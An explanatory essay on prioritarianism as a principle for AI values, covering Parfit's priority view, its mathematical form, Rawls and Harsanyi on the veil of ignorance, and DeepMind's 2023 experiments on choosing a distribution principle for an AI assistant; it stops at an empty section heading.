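# Prioritarianism as a principle for choosing AI values

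## Parfit's priority view, 1991

Prioritarianism, or the priority view, is the position in moral philosophy that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. It is one answer to the question of whom an AI system should help when it can help some people more than others, which anyone choosing the system's values has to face. The system could do the most good in total, or it could first help the people who have least. If it helps them first, somebody has to decide how much total good to give up for their sake.

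The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit started the modern debate about the priority view with *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas in November 1991. He begins with a case from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the disabled child would gain from the city. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, and they are at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The parents can therefore give 5 units to the child who is better off either way, or 1 unit to the child who is worse off either way. Nagel thinks it is more urgent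 to help the disabled child, though other considerations might outweigh that urgency. He calls the move to the city an egalitarian decision, but Parfit doubts that this is the right name for it.

Utilitarians believe that the best outcome has the greatest sum of benefits, whoever receives them. The benefits total 34 in the suburb and 30 in the city, so a utilitarian family moves to the suburb. Telic egalitarians believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others ("telic" because they are concerned with how good the outcome is). Nearly all of them also believe that it is better for people to be better off, since otherwise they would have no reason to prefer everyone flourishing to everyone being equally miserable. They therefore weigh the two concerns, and may choose the city because the gap between the children is 10 there and 16 in the suburb. Prioritarians may also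 choose the city, because they think that raising a child from 9 to 10 may matter more than raising a child from 20 to 25. The gap between the children plays no part in their reasoning. The maximin rule is to pick the option in which the worst-off person is as well off as possible, however much others lose, so a family that follows it moves to the city.

Three of these four rules can lead the family to choose the same house, which is one reason people confuse them. But if the suburb would take the healthy child to 500 instead of 25, maximin would still send the family to the city for the sake of a single unit. A prioritarian could say that the 480 extra units are worth more than that one. In *Equality and Priority*, a shortened version of the lecture, Parfit (1997) says that the priority is "not, however, absolute", so large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh it.

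### Equal units and absolute levels

Parfit stipulates that each unit in his figures is a roughly equal benefit no matter who gets it, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. He warns that the figures look more precise than the facts are. The units can be improvements in health, education or length of life, but not sums of money, because an extra hundred pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians can already argue for redistribution on that basis. On the priority view, an equal benefit also matters less morally when it goes to someone who is already well off.

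The two ideas can lead to opposite conclusions. Some people with severe mental illness may gain less than others from each unit of resources. Utilitarians would then have to give them fewer resources. Prioritarians might well give them more, because they hold that benefits to the worse off matter more, regardless of how efficiently anyone turns resources into well-being.

Writing on automated decisions sometimes blurs this distinction. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, define prioritarianism in terms of resources, so that the more a person already has, the lower the moral value of giving that person more. This definition is sound under their assumption that a given amount of the resource is equally valuable to everyone. But nobody who distributes actual money can rely on that assumption, and without it a utilitarian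 could accept the same definition.

On the priority view, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms, though the view is easily misread as being about comparisons between people. Parfit draws an analogy with people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe. They are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a benefit to someone at 9 has the same weight whether everyone else is at 9 or at 900. Parfit suspects that Nagel, if pressed, would think it just as urgent to treat the disabled child if there were no luckier sibling, in which case Nagel was expressing a prioritarian thought in the language of equality.

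### The levelling down objection

This distinction matters to Parfit mainly because the levelling down objection applies to telic egalitarians but not to prioritarians. If inequality is in itself bad, removing it must be in one way an improvement, however it is done. If half of a population were sighted and half blind, a surgeon who took one eye from each sighted person and gave it to a blind person would do the blind a great deal of good. Parfit is inclined to accept a policy of that kind in an imagined world where every birth produces one sighted and one blind twin. If someone instead destroyed the eyes of the sighted and gave the blind nothing, everyone would be equal, and a telic egalitarian would have to admit that this was in one way an improvement, even though it benefited nobody.

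The objection is that nothing about the result of blinding people would be good. Egalitarians who also value well-being can agree that blinding people would be wrong and that the result would be terrible on balance, but this doesn't answer the objection. Moderate egalitarians face it too. They prefer an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, because half the people gain and nobody loses. (They might still rank half at 70 and half at 200 below everyone at 100, so their concern for equality can affect their rankings.) But they must still count the inequality as a defect in an outcome that is worse for no one, while prioritarians see no defect in it.

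In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the American philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than a world where everyone is, and he denies that this is absurd. He thinks it is unfair that some people are blind through no fault of their own while others see. But he writes that "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some," and he does not think it would be better to blind everyone.

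He also argues that the objection seems crushing because people tacitly accept what he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be in any respect worse, or better, than another if there is no one for whom it is worse, or better. He offers cases where we reject the Slogan, such as an afterlife that contains only sinners, who fare better than they would have deserved even if they had been saints. Many people would call this unjust, and so in one respect worse than an afterlife in which the sinners get what they deserve, although it is not worse for the sinners. Temkin adds an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson that prioritarians also depart from the spirit of the Slogan. Most prioritarians think an outcome is better if a given benefit goes to a worse-off person rather than a better-off one, even though the benefit is no larger. So they too think the value of an outcome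 depends on more than how much good it does people.

This works against anyone who rests the objection on the Slogan, but Parfit does not. He thinks the Slogan is less convincing than the objection and so cannot strengthen it. Without the Slogan, the objection rests on a direct reaction to the case of the blinded, one that Parfit feels strongly and Temkin does not share. Argument can probably go no further here. Parfit concludes that the objection has "great force" but is "not, I think, decisive".

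People who are persuaded by the levelling down objection can retreat to deontic egalitarianism or to the priority view, and Parfit compares the two using an example called the Divided World. The two halves of humanity are unaware of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The average is higher in the unequal state (150), but many of us would still think that state worse. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing. They escape the levelling down objection because they do not think inequality is bad in itself, but they cannot say that the unequal state is worse, since neither half has wronged the other. Prioritarians can say so, because with a move to equality each person in the worse-off half would gain 40 and each person in the better-off half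 would lose 60, and the gain may count for more than the loss. The priority view thus keeps the egalitarian's verdict on the Divided World and avoids the objection about the blind, and I suspect most of its converts adopted it for that combination.

### What the lecture leaves open

Parfit does not say how much priority the worse off should get. He writes that we must simply use our judgement to decide how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh a benefit to the worse off. A designer who wants a rule for a machine will find that unhelpful, though egalitarians who balance equality against total well-being have the same difficulty.

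Parfit also leaves open whether the worse off are those who are worse off now, those who are worse off over their lives as a whole, or those with the most urgent needs. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment brings little relief, and everyone involved would rather have the holiday. Someone who still puts the treatment first is giving lesser benefits to people who are, on the whole, better off. Parfit does not find this absurd, but he sets it aside and assumes that in his examples the people who are worse off at the time are also worse off over their lives. This assumption is harmless in a lecture but less so for an AI assistant, which may have information about what a person needs this afternoon and almost none about the rest of that person's life.

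Parfit also sets desert and entitlement aside by assuming that nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else and nobody has a prior claim to the goods. This limits the force of the common complaint that the priority view ignores personal responsibility, since he states the view for cases in which questions of responsibility do not arise. The complaint still has some force because he believes most cases are, at the fundamental level, of this kind. Prioritarians who disagree with him about that can amend the view, and *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* proposes a version that takes responsibility into account.

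### The formula

Since the 1970s, economists have worked with a mathematical form of the same idea, which philosophers have since taken up. To apply it, one passes each person's well-being through a function that always rises but ever more slowly, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the greatest sum. Adler and Norheim (2022) point out in *Prioritarianism in Practice* that Parfit's lecture does not contain this formula and that he was not the first philosopher to discuss the view.

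The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) adopts this as its definition and explains that only the prioritarian recipe meets all of the following conditions. The rule must consider only well-being, treat everyone alike, and count it an improvement when someone gains and no one loses. It must also count it an improvement to move well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person when none is lost and the gap narrows, as when someone at 10 gives 3 units to someone at 2. Utilitarianism fails this condition because it counts the transfer as neutral. The rule's verdict must not depend on people whom the choice does not affect, which is a formal version of the altitude analogy. Finally, the rule must be continuous, meaning that a sufficiently small change in people's levels never overturns a verdict.

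Giving the worse off absolute priority violates continuity, while giving them extra weight need not. Nebel (2021) illustrates this in *Utils and Shmutils* with leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties between the worst off by comparing the next worst off, and so on. Leximin ranks an outcome where two people are at 1 and 3 above one where they are at 1 and 2. But if the first person falls even slightly below 1 in the former outcome, leximin ranks the latter higher, no matter how much better off the second person would be in the former.

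The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore agree with a prioritarian about every case for different reasons, so we can't always tell from people's choices which view they hold.

The most common choice of function is

f(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln u when γ = 1,

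where u is a person's well-being and γ, the priority parameter, sets how fast the moral weight of a benefit falls as its recipient is better off. With γ at zero, f(u) is just u, and we are back with utilitarianism. Very large values approach maximin. In between, a small benefit to someone with half as much well-being as you counts 2^γ times as much as the same benefit to you: twice as much at γ = 1, four times as much at γ = 2.

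Take two people at 16 and 64. Option X raises the first to 25. Option Y raises the second to 100.

| Rule | What X adds to the sum | What Y adds to the sum | Better option | Gain to the first person that would match Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (utilitarianism) | 9 | 36 | Y | 36 |
| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Y | 20 |
| γ = 1 | 0.446 | 0.446 | tie | 9 |
| γ = 2 | 0.0225 | 0.0056 | X | about 1.6 |
| Maximin | – | – | X | any gain at all |

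The last column matters most. If X raises the first person only from 16 to 16.1, it is still the better option under maximin, but with γ = 2, Y is better by a factor of about fourteen. A larger γ lowers the gain X needs to beat Y, but not to zero. At γ = 4, a gain of 0.1 is enough and a gain of 0.05 is not. For any finite γ, some benefits to the worst off are too small to justify what everyone else would give up for them.

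Parfit's own cases are demanding by this measure. In Nagel's case, γ = 1 favours moving the family to the suburb, and the city comes out ahead only when γ is nearly 2. In the Divided World, with γ = 1, half at 100 and half at 200 narrowly beats everyone at 140. In later printings Parfit changed the 140 to 145, which makes the unequal state narrowly lose. He called such numbers imprecise and would not have wanted anyone to rely on them, but they suggest that a mild priority for the worse off has less effect than readers of the lecture might expect.

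These results also depend on where we put zero. Multiplying every level by the same number changes no verdict, but adding the same number to every level can. If we add 100 to every level in the example, X takes the first person from 116 to 125 and Y takes the second from 164 to 200. With γ = 2, the better option then switches from X to Y, although each person gains the same amount as before. The formula also breaks down if anyone falls below zero (or, when γ is 1 or more, if anyone is at zero), and it seems possible for a life to contain so much suffering that it is worse than a neutral one. Nebel shows a problem with trying to fix this by always placing zero at the lowest level that anyone could reach in the choice at hand. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, γ is 0.5, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. The formula ranks helping both higher. But if we add a third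 option that makes both of them worse off by 100, which nobody would ever take, zero moves down and the formula ranks helping Bob alone higher. Nebel concludes that we should reject this whole family of functions. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to program the priority view in its usual form, but not for Parfit, who never offered a function.

### Rawls as the extreme case

In an appendix, Parfit discusses John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that social and economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (*A Theory of Justice*, 1971). Parfit says this seems to be an extreme version of the priority view, one that gives absolute priority to the worse off, but he adds three qualifications. The principle applies only to the basic structure of society, and only together with Rawls's other principles, which require equal liberty and equality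 of opportunity. It also concerns the representative member of the worst-off group, not individuals. A rule telling an AI system to help whichever individual is worst off, in every task, drops all three qualifications and is much more extreme than Rawls's principle.

Parfit finds Rawls inconsistent about cases where the better off can gain while the worst off stay exactly where they are. In different passages, Rawls implies that this is worse than equality, just as good, and better. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's considered view because Rawls argues from what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Not knowing which position they will occupy, they would hardly refuse gains that might be their own. On this reading, Rawls, like a prioritarian, cares about absolute levels.

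Parfit cannot see why someone who cares only about absolute levels would make the priority absolute, so that even a tiny gain for the representative member of the worst-off group outweighs any gain, however large, for everyone else. He thinks the explanation has to appeal to equality. Rawls starts from equal shares, because nobody deserves their natural talents, and then allows departures from equality as long as they are not worse for those who end up with least. This gives the worst off a veto over inequalities. On this explanation, the absolute priority comes from a belief in equality, which prioritarians do not hold.

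## Risk and the veil of ignorance, from Rawls and Harsanyi to 2021

Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance is about risk. The people behind the veil choose principles for their society out of self-interest, but they cannot tailor the rules to suit the rich or the talented because they may be neither. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, the paper on DeepMind's 2023 experiments, explains that many people regard the result as fair because the procedure gives nobody an unfair advantage. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1950s and arrived at a form of utilitarianism.

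### From the veil to maximin, or to the average

Nagel's family example can illustrate both arguments. Suppose the two children must choose between the city (20 and 10) and the suburb (25 and 9) before they know which of them will have the disability.

On Rawls's view, the children have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the two positions, so they cannot work out which home is better on average, but they can compare the worst positions. They care far more about securing a tolerable minimum than about anything they might gain above it, and a bad choice could leave them with a life they could hardly accept. Rawls argues in *A Theory of Justice* that under these conditions it makes sense to choose as if one were going to end up at the bottom. The children therefore pick the city, where the worst position is worth 10 rather than 9. But the argument needs all of its conditions, and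 Nagel's case fits them poorly, since a drop from 10 to 9 is hardly the difference between a tolerable life and an intolerable one.

Harsanyi has the children assume that each of them is equally likely to occupy either position. A rational person then multiplies the utility of each position by its probability and adds up the results. With n positions, each with probability 1/n, the sum is the average utility, which is 15 in the city and 17 in the suburb, so the children pick the suburb. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, notes that Rawls explicitly rejects the assumption of equal probabilities, so Rawls and Harsanyi disagree first about what the chooser may assume and then about what to choose.

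Neither argument leads to the priority view. The utilities that Harsanyi's chooser assigns already allow for money doing less for the rich and for any dislike of gambling. Parfit stipulates that his units are equal benefits. A self-interested person who might be either child has no evident reason to give a unit at level 9 more weight than a unit at level 20, because that would discount the same thing twice.

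Parfit does not try to derive his view this way. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), he imagines imposing a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. If you objected, he could reply that you would have accepted the gamble behind the veil, but like the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he thinks this reply is not good enough. He adds that because utilitarianism is roughly self-interested rationality plus impartiality, an argument that starts from those two things can do little to support it.

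The philosopher Lara Buchak has looked for a position between Harsanyi and Rawls by changing how the chooser treats risk. In her theory, as Weithman explains it, the chooser values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is Harsanyi's calculation. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, it is maximin. Buchak's example of a risk-averse function is r(p) = p², which gives the city 10 + ¼ × 10 = 12.5 and the suburb 9 + ¼ × 16 = 13. Children who treat risk this way still choose the suburb. They would choose the city only if r(½) were below one sixth.

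Buchak adds that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She concludes that we ought to give extra, but not absolute, weight to the interests of the relatively worse off. In practice this is close to the priority view, but the weights depend on people's rank, not their absolute level. Suppose a third child, whom the choice does not affect, joins the family. With r(p) = p², a benefit to the worse-off sibling counts three times as much as the same benefit to the better-off one if the third child is worse off than both, but only 5/3 times as much if the third child is better off than both. On Parfit's altitude analogy, the third child's position would make no difference to the siblings' relative weights.

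Weithman's own objection is to the equal probabilities. To use them for Rawls's question about the basic structure of society, Buchak's choosers must know how many people each set of principles would put in each social class. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles they must consider, and argues that choosers of fundamental principles should not have the information anyway. He allows that her rule may suit other distributive questions. His objection is much weaker where the group is small and anyone can count the positions.

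### One person at risk

In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used risk to argue against the priority view. Their argument begins with one person who may develop either a slight or a severe impairment. In Parfit's version, Dick is unconscious and equally likely to become slightly or very severely disabled. His doctors must choose now between a treatment that would partly cure the severe condition and one that would completely cure the slight condition. Curing the slight condition would benefit him slightly more.

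Parfit illustrates the problem with figures for a parallel case. Dick is equally likely to be badly off or well off. If he is badly off he is at 10, and the first treatment would raise him to 20. If he is well off he is at 80, and the second would raise him to 91. His expected level is 50 with the first treatment and 50.5 with the second. Nobody else is affected, so it seems reasonable to give him the second. But prioritarians give more weight to the 10 units he would gain if badly off, so they favour the first.

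Now suppose there are two people, and we can raise either Tom from 10 to 20 or Ted from 80 to 91. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with prioritarians that we should help Tom, but they object that prioritarians must treat this case and Dick's alike. If the doctors treat the slight condition and Dick turns out to have the severe one, they can tell him that they gave him the better gamble. If they helped Ted, they could not say this to Tom, because he had no chance of gaining from that help. Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring that people have separate lives. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that prioritarians also ignore the unity of a single life, because they treat Dick's two possible futures as if they belonged to two people.

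Parfit answers that doctors who decide for an unconscious patient may rightly refuse risks that the patient could rationally take. If Dick were awake and asked for the second treatment, they could respect his wishes, since the priority view need not be the whole of morality. His answer is plausible when the treatments differ by half a unit in expected benefit, but much harder to accept when the difference is larger. With γ = 1, raising Dick from 10 to 20 still outweighs raising him from 80 to 150, so the doctors would have to prefer an expected level of 50 to one of 80, even though Dick might well have chosen otherwise.

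He does better with a case in which either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80 or the reverse, and we don't know which. The result then depends on how we apply the formula. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, distinguish two approaches. The ex ante approach transforms each person's expected well-being before adding up, while the ex post approach transforms the well-being in each possible outcome and then takes the expected sum. The table shows which benefit each position favours, assuming that the worse off get more than very slight priority.

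| Case | Utilitarianism | Ex ante priority | Ex post priority | Otsuka and Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is at 10, Ted at 80 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| One is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which | 80 to 91 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Dick alone is equally likely to be at 10 or 80 | 80 to 91 | 80 to 91 | 10 to 20 | 80 to 91 |

Tom's prospects in the middle row are the same as Dick's. If we help Ted and Tom turns out to be badly off, we can tell Tom too that we gave him the better gamble. Otsuka thinks this would not satisfy Tom, and Parfit asks why it should satisfy Dick. One answer is that in the middle row somebody is certain to be badly off. Parfit replies that if an act is right because it would certainly have some good effect, an act with an even chance of that effect is right for the same reason. This is a serious problem for Otsuka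 and Voorhoeve, but it also leaves prioritarians committed to the verdict about Dick that many people find odd.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve also claim that the moral weight of a risk changes when its possible losses and gains fall on different people. Suppose Jack, who is 40, can have a treatment that takes him to 70 or one with equal chances of taking him to 60 or to 90, and the gamble is just worth taking. Now suppose we can either ensure that Jack and Jill both live to 70 or take a gamble with equal chances that Jack dies at 60 and Jill at 70, or that Jack dies at 70 and Jill at 90. The possible gain and loss are the same as before, but only Jack can lose and only Jill can gain. Parfit agrees that this gamble may be wrong even if the first is not, because he thinks we should also give priority to people with poor prospects. The first gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75, but the second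 lowers it to 65 while raising Jill's to 80.

This explanation works, but it makes the view less simple. Parfit now gives priority both to people whose lives go badly and to people whose prospects are poor, and he only partly explains how to weigh the two. A designer following him could not simply apply the formula to outcomes and add up the results.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider Dick in isolation from everyone else. If they compared him with other people, they might also favour treating the severe condition, because that would reduce inequality. They would then disagree with Parfit only about the reason. Parfit accepts the test of isolation and offers his own case, in which either fifteen people suffer a hundred years of agony each, or a billion people suffer one minute each. The total is slightly greater for the billion, and neither world contains any inequality, yet the first seems clearly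 worse. He thinks only prioritarians can explain this. But a utilitarian can explain it too if a century of agony is more than proportionally worse for the person who endures it.

### What people choose behind a veil

Political scientists have also tested Rawls's prediction about what people would choose. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested whether people in conditions resembling Rawls's would agree unanimously on a principle, and whether they would choose the difference principle. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that groups in the team's experiments from that year discussed four options: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximising the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Every group reached agreement, as Rawls expected, but 25 of the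 27 chose the average with a floor.

This counts against maximin, but a principle with a floor also differs from the priority view. Nobody may fall below the floor, however much that lowers the average, and above it a gain to the poorest counts no more than an equal gain to the richest. None of the options simply gave extra weight to the worse off, so we can't infer from the result how many people would have chosen that.

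Later experiments let people choose how much to give up to improve the poorer position. In one by Schildberg-Hörisch, 167 students divided 12 points between two positions without knowing which would be theirs, and half of anything they moved to the poorer position disappeared. On average they moved 3.5 points, and only 14% behaved as maximin requires. They moved almost as much, 3.1 points, when the same choice was a gamble that affected nobody else. In a similar experiment by Heufer and colleagues, 51 of 92 students showed no detectable difference between the two kinds of choice, 24 gave more to the poorer position when another person was involved, and 17 gave less. Much of the apparent concern for the worst off behind a veil may therefore be caution about one's own money.

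Psychologists have used the veil to test how it affects people's moral judgments. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, some of whom considered a dilemma from behind a veil before judging the ordinary version. Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, describes a hospital scenario in which taking one patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. Participants in the veil group imagined a 10% chance of being the patient and a 90% chance of being one of the victims, so taking the oxygen away would raise their chance of survival from 10% to 90%. They were significantly more likely than the other participants to choose saving the nine. Veil reasoning also made people more willing to send a real $200 to a charity that could cure two people of blindness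 in India rather than to a charity that could cure one person in the United States.

Huang and colleagues describe these choices as more utilitarian, but most prioritarians would make them too. All ten people in the hospital have their lives at stake, so unless they differ greatly in other ways, nine benefits outweigh one on either view. Maximin favors neither option, because somebody dies whatever the doctors do. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism canSeparate only when a small gain to the worst-off group competes with a larger gain to people who already have more, as in Nagel's family, and the hospital case involves no such conflict.

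Schokkaert and Tarroux review evidence that bears more directly on the priority view, including studies of the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which is the condition on transfers from a better-off to a worse-off person that utilitarianism fails, applied here to incomes. Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students in five cities whether a community would be better off with incomes of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 or of 1, 5, 6, 10 and 13. The second list moves one unit from the middle person to the second poorest. Across the study's tests of the principle, only 47% of answers to numerical questions agreed with it, and 33% of answers to verbal ones. Almost everyone approved of a transfer from the richest to the poorest. Those who rejected the transfer to the second poorest seem to have minded that it left the poorest person further behind the next one up, a comparison between people that has no place in Parfit's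 view.

People also judge incomes differently as outside observers than behind a veil of ignorance. Amiel and colleagues asked some students to judge incomes in an imaginary country as outside observers, and others to imagine having an equal chance of living in any of its five regions. The observers respected the transfer principle more often, except in Israel. In a study by Bosmans and Schokkaert, at most 13% of respondents choosing between firms with different pay scales followed the rules of expected utility on which Harsanyi's argument relies. A person's choice behind a veil is therefore a poor guide to what they would think fair as an impartial judge.

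Most of this evidence is about income, not well-being. Utilitarians can therefore approve of these transfers too, and someone who rejects one might still accept the same transfer of well-being. Even for income, how much concern people show for the worse off depends heavily on the question. In a Finnish survey, most respondents opposed taxing high earners to benefit low earners when part of the money would be lost in the transfer, which implies a value below 0.5 for the income equivalent of γ. When they chose between two sets of wages, their answers implied a value above 3. In surveys about health care, however, almost all respondents reject simply adding up years of healthy life and want to give the worse off some extra weight.

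## The 2023 experiments on choosing a principle for an AI assistant

The idea of choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance comes from Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if developers had found that theory, evidence and reason alone would not persuade everyone else, because people hold a variety of reasonable beliefs about value. The developers would be imposing their values on people who reject them, and with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. Developers could instead look for principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights, or combine people's views by voting. They could also ask what people would choose behind a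 veil of ignorance, where they knew neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs.

Gabriel thinks such people would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody and, more tentatively, would want humans to be able to control it. Without knowing how rich they were, they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, which would move them towards "egalitarian or prioritarian principles". In Parfit's terms, a dislike of gaps is an egalitarian reason. Gabriel adds that on a strong version of these principles AI must bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which is close to Rawls's difference principle. Elsewhere in the paper, his list of possible values for AI includes everyone's combined interests, weighted in favour of the worst off, which is closer to the priority view. Gabriel doesn't need to separate these rules because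 he is defending a procedure, but anyone studying which rule people choose would need to.

### One session of the task

Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and six colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the proposal in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*.

For the first study, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online research. They told each participant that she would harvest trees alongside three other people and an AI assistant, but the other people were bots. Each of the four players was randomly assigned a field, and the fields ranged from dense to sparse. Participants earned a bonus of up to £1.50, which rose with every tree harvested from their own field, including those the assistant collected.

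The researchers also tell her that she was randomly chosen as the group's decision-maker and that the others will never find out. She must choose between two principles for the assistant, which the study calls the maximization principle and the prioritarian principle. Under the first, labeled "Collect as many trees as possible", the assistant helps the players in the denser fields, where its work yields more. Under the second, it collects trees for the players who are "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Bar charts show her how each principle would divide the assistant's help, and she answers two questions to check her understanding.

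A participant in the control group learns which field is hers before she chooses a principle, while one behind the veil learns it afterwards. Each participant then sees a chart of everyone's harvest, explains her choice in her own words, and says which principle she would choose in another round with a newly drawn field. The session takes about eleven minutes and ends with questions about her politics and attitude to risk. Afterwards the researchers admit the deception and pay everyone the full harvesting bonus, so nobody loses money by being generous.

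This veil hides much less than Gabriel's. The participant does not know which field is hers, but she still knows her moral beliefs. The experiment can therefore show what people choose when they cannot favour themselves, but Gabriel's problem was that people disagree about values even when they are not being selfish. In a laboratory experiment described by UniDistance Suisse, a Swiss distance-learning university, participants who first stated their moral views behind a veil went on to make less selfish but more polarised choices, because they held opposing ideals of fairness.

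### The effect on people's choices

The five studies used different versions of this session. Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who answered every comprehension question correctly.

| Study | What was different | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session described above | 239 | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | .003 |
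| 2 | Same session, larger sample | 890 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | .002 |
| 3 | Harvesting in a real-time video game | 891 | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | .036 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | .049 |
| 5 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | 196 | not significant | .21 |

The odds of a choice are the probability that someone makes it divided by the probability that they don't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the study's prioritarian principle behind the veil divided by the odds in the control group. A ratio of 1 would mean that the veil made no difference. If 50% of the control group chose the principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% chose it behind the veil. If 25% of the control group chose it, the same ratio would mean 46%, so a ratio of 2.6 does not mean that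 2.6 times as many people chose the principle. We can't convert the published ratios into shares this way, because the statistical model also allows for the effect of a participant's field on choices in the control group.

Weidinger and colleagues say that a majority behind the veil told the assistant to help the least advantaged. A chart in DeepMind's announcement of the results, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), shows the likelihood of this choice as almost 0.75 behind the veil and almost 0.25 in the control group. These figures are rough, since the chart's description also calls the control bar about half as tall as the other. They imply an odds ratio of 9, which fits the first study but not the two largest. The control figure is also surprisingly low. Players in the sparser fields gained from the prioritarian principle, so if everyone in the control group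 had simply followed their own interest, about half should have chosen it.

Studies 2 and 3 deserve the most weight because they had by far the largest samples and the researchers registered their plans in advance. In study 3, participants steered a figure around a field for sixty seconds while the assistant moved between fields, and they learned the two principles from short videos instead of bar charts. The veil's effect was similar in both studies and much smaller than in study 1.

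Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern appeared in all five variations, and Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, repeats this, but the paper itself makes an exception of study 5. Participants in that study saw the same bar charts as in study 1, without a verbal description of either principle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to reason about morality. The particular words may also have mattered, because one label mentions disadvantaged players and the other mentions nobody, so participants could easily tell which choice would look kinder. The control group read the same labels, but people who don't know which principle would benefit them have fewer other reasons to choose one. With only 196 people, study 5 could also easily have missed a moderate effect. Study 4, which was barely larger, only just reached significance.

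### Choosing again after the veil lifts

In the imagined second round, Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people whose first choice had benefited them but would no longer do so. For example, a participant might have chosen the study's prioritarian principle, turned out to have a sparse field, and now have a dense one. If she chose the same principle again, the researchers counted this as reflective endorsement. They based the test on Rawls's idea that people would still accept their principles once the veil had lifted.

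Among participants in this position, those who had chosen behind the veil repeated their choice more often than the control group in the first three studies (odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3), but there was no significant difference in studies 4 and 5. In study 2, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen the study's prioritarian principle kept it when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the maximization principle, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil did not make people more likely to keep whichever principle they had chosen.

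Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness, which leads them to help the worst off and then stand by that choice. But the same pattern could appear if the veil changed nobody's values and only separated people already committed to helping the worst off from people who were selfish. Suppose half the participants always want to help the poorest players and the other half always want the largest bonus for themselves. In the control group, everyone with a sparse field chooses the study's prioritarian principle, but only half of them keep to it when they move to a dense field. Behind the veil, the selfish half choose the maximization principle because it gives them a larger bonus on average. Only the committed half choose the prioritarian principle, and all of them keep to it. In both groups, everyone who chose the maximization principle abandons it once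 it no longer gives them the larger bonus. The real percentages are less extreme but follow the same pattern.

The second round also carried no bonus, so participants lost no money by repeating a generous choice. In study 3, the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 participants from this analysis because those participants had harvested so much or so little that their rank in the group no longer matched their field.

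### The reasons people gave

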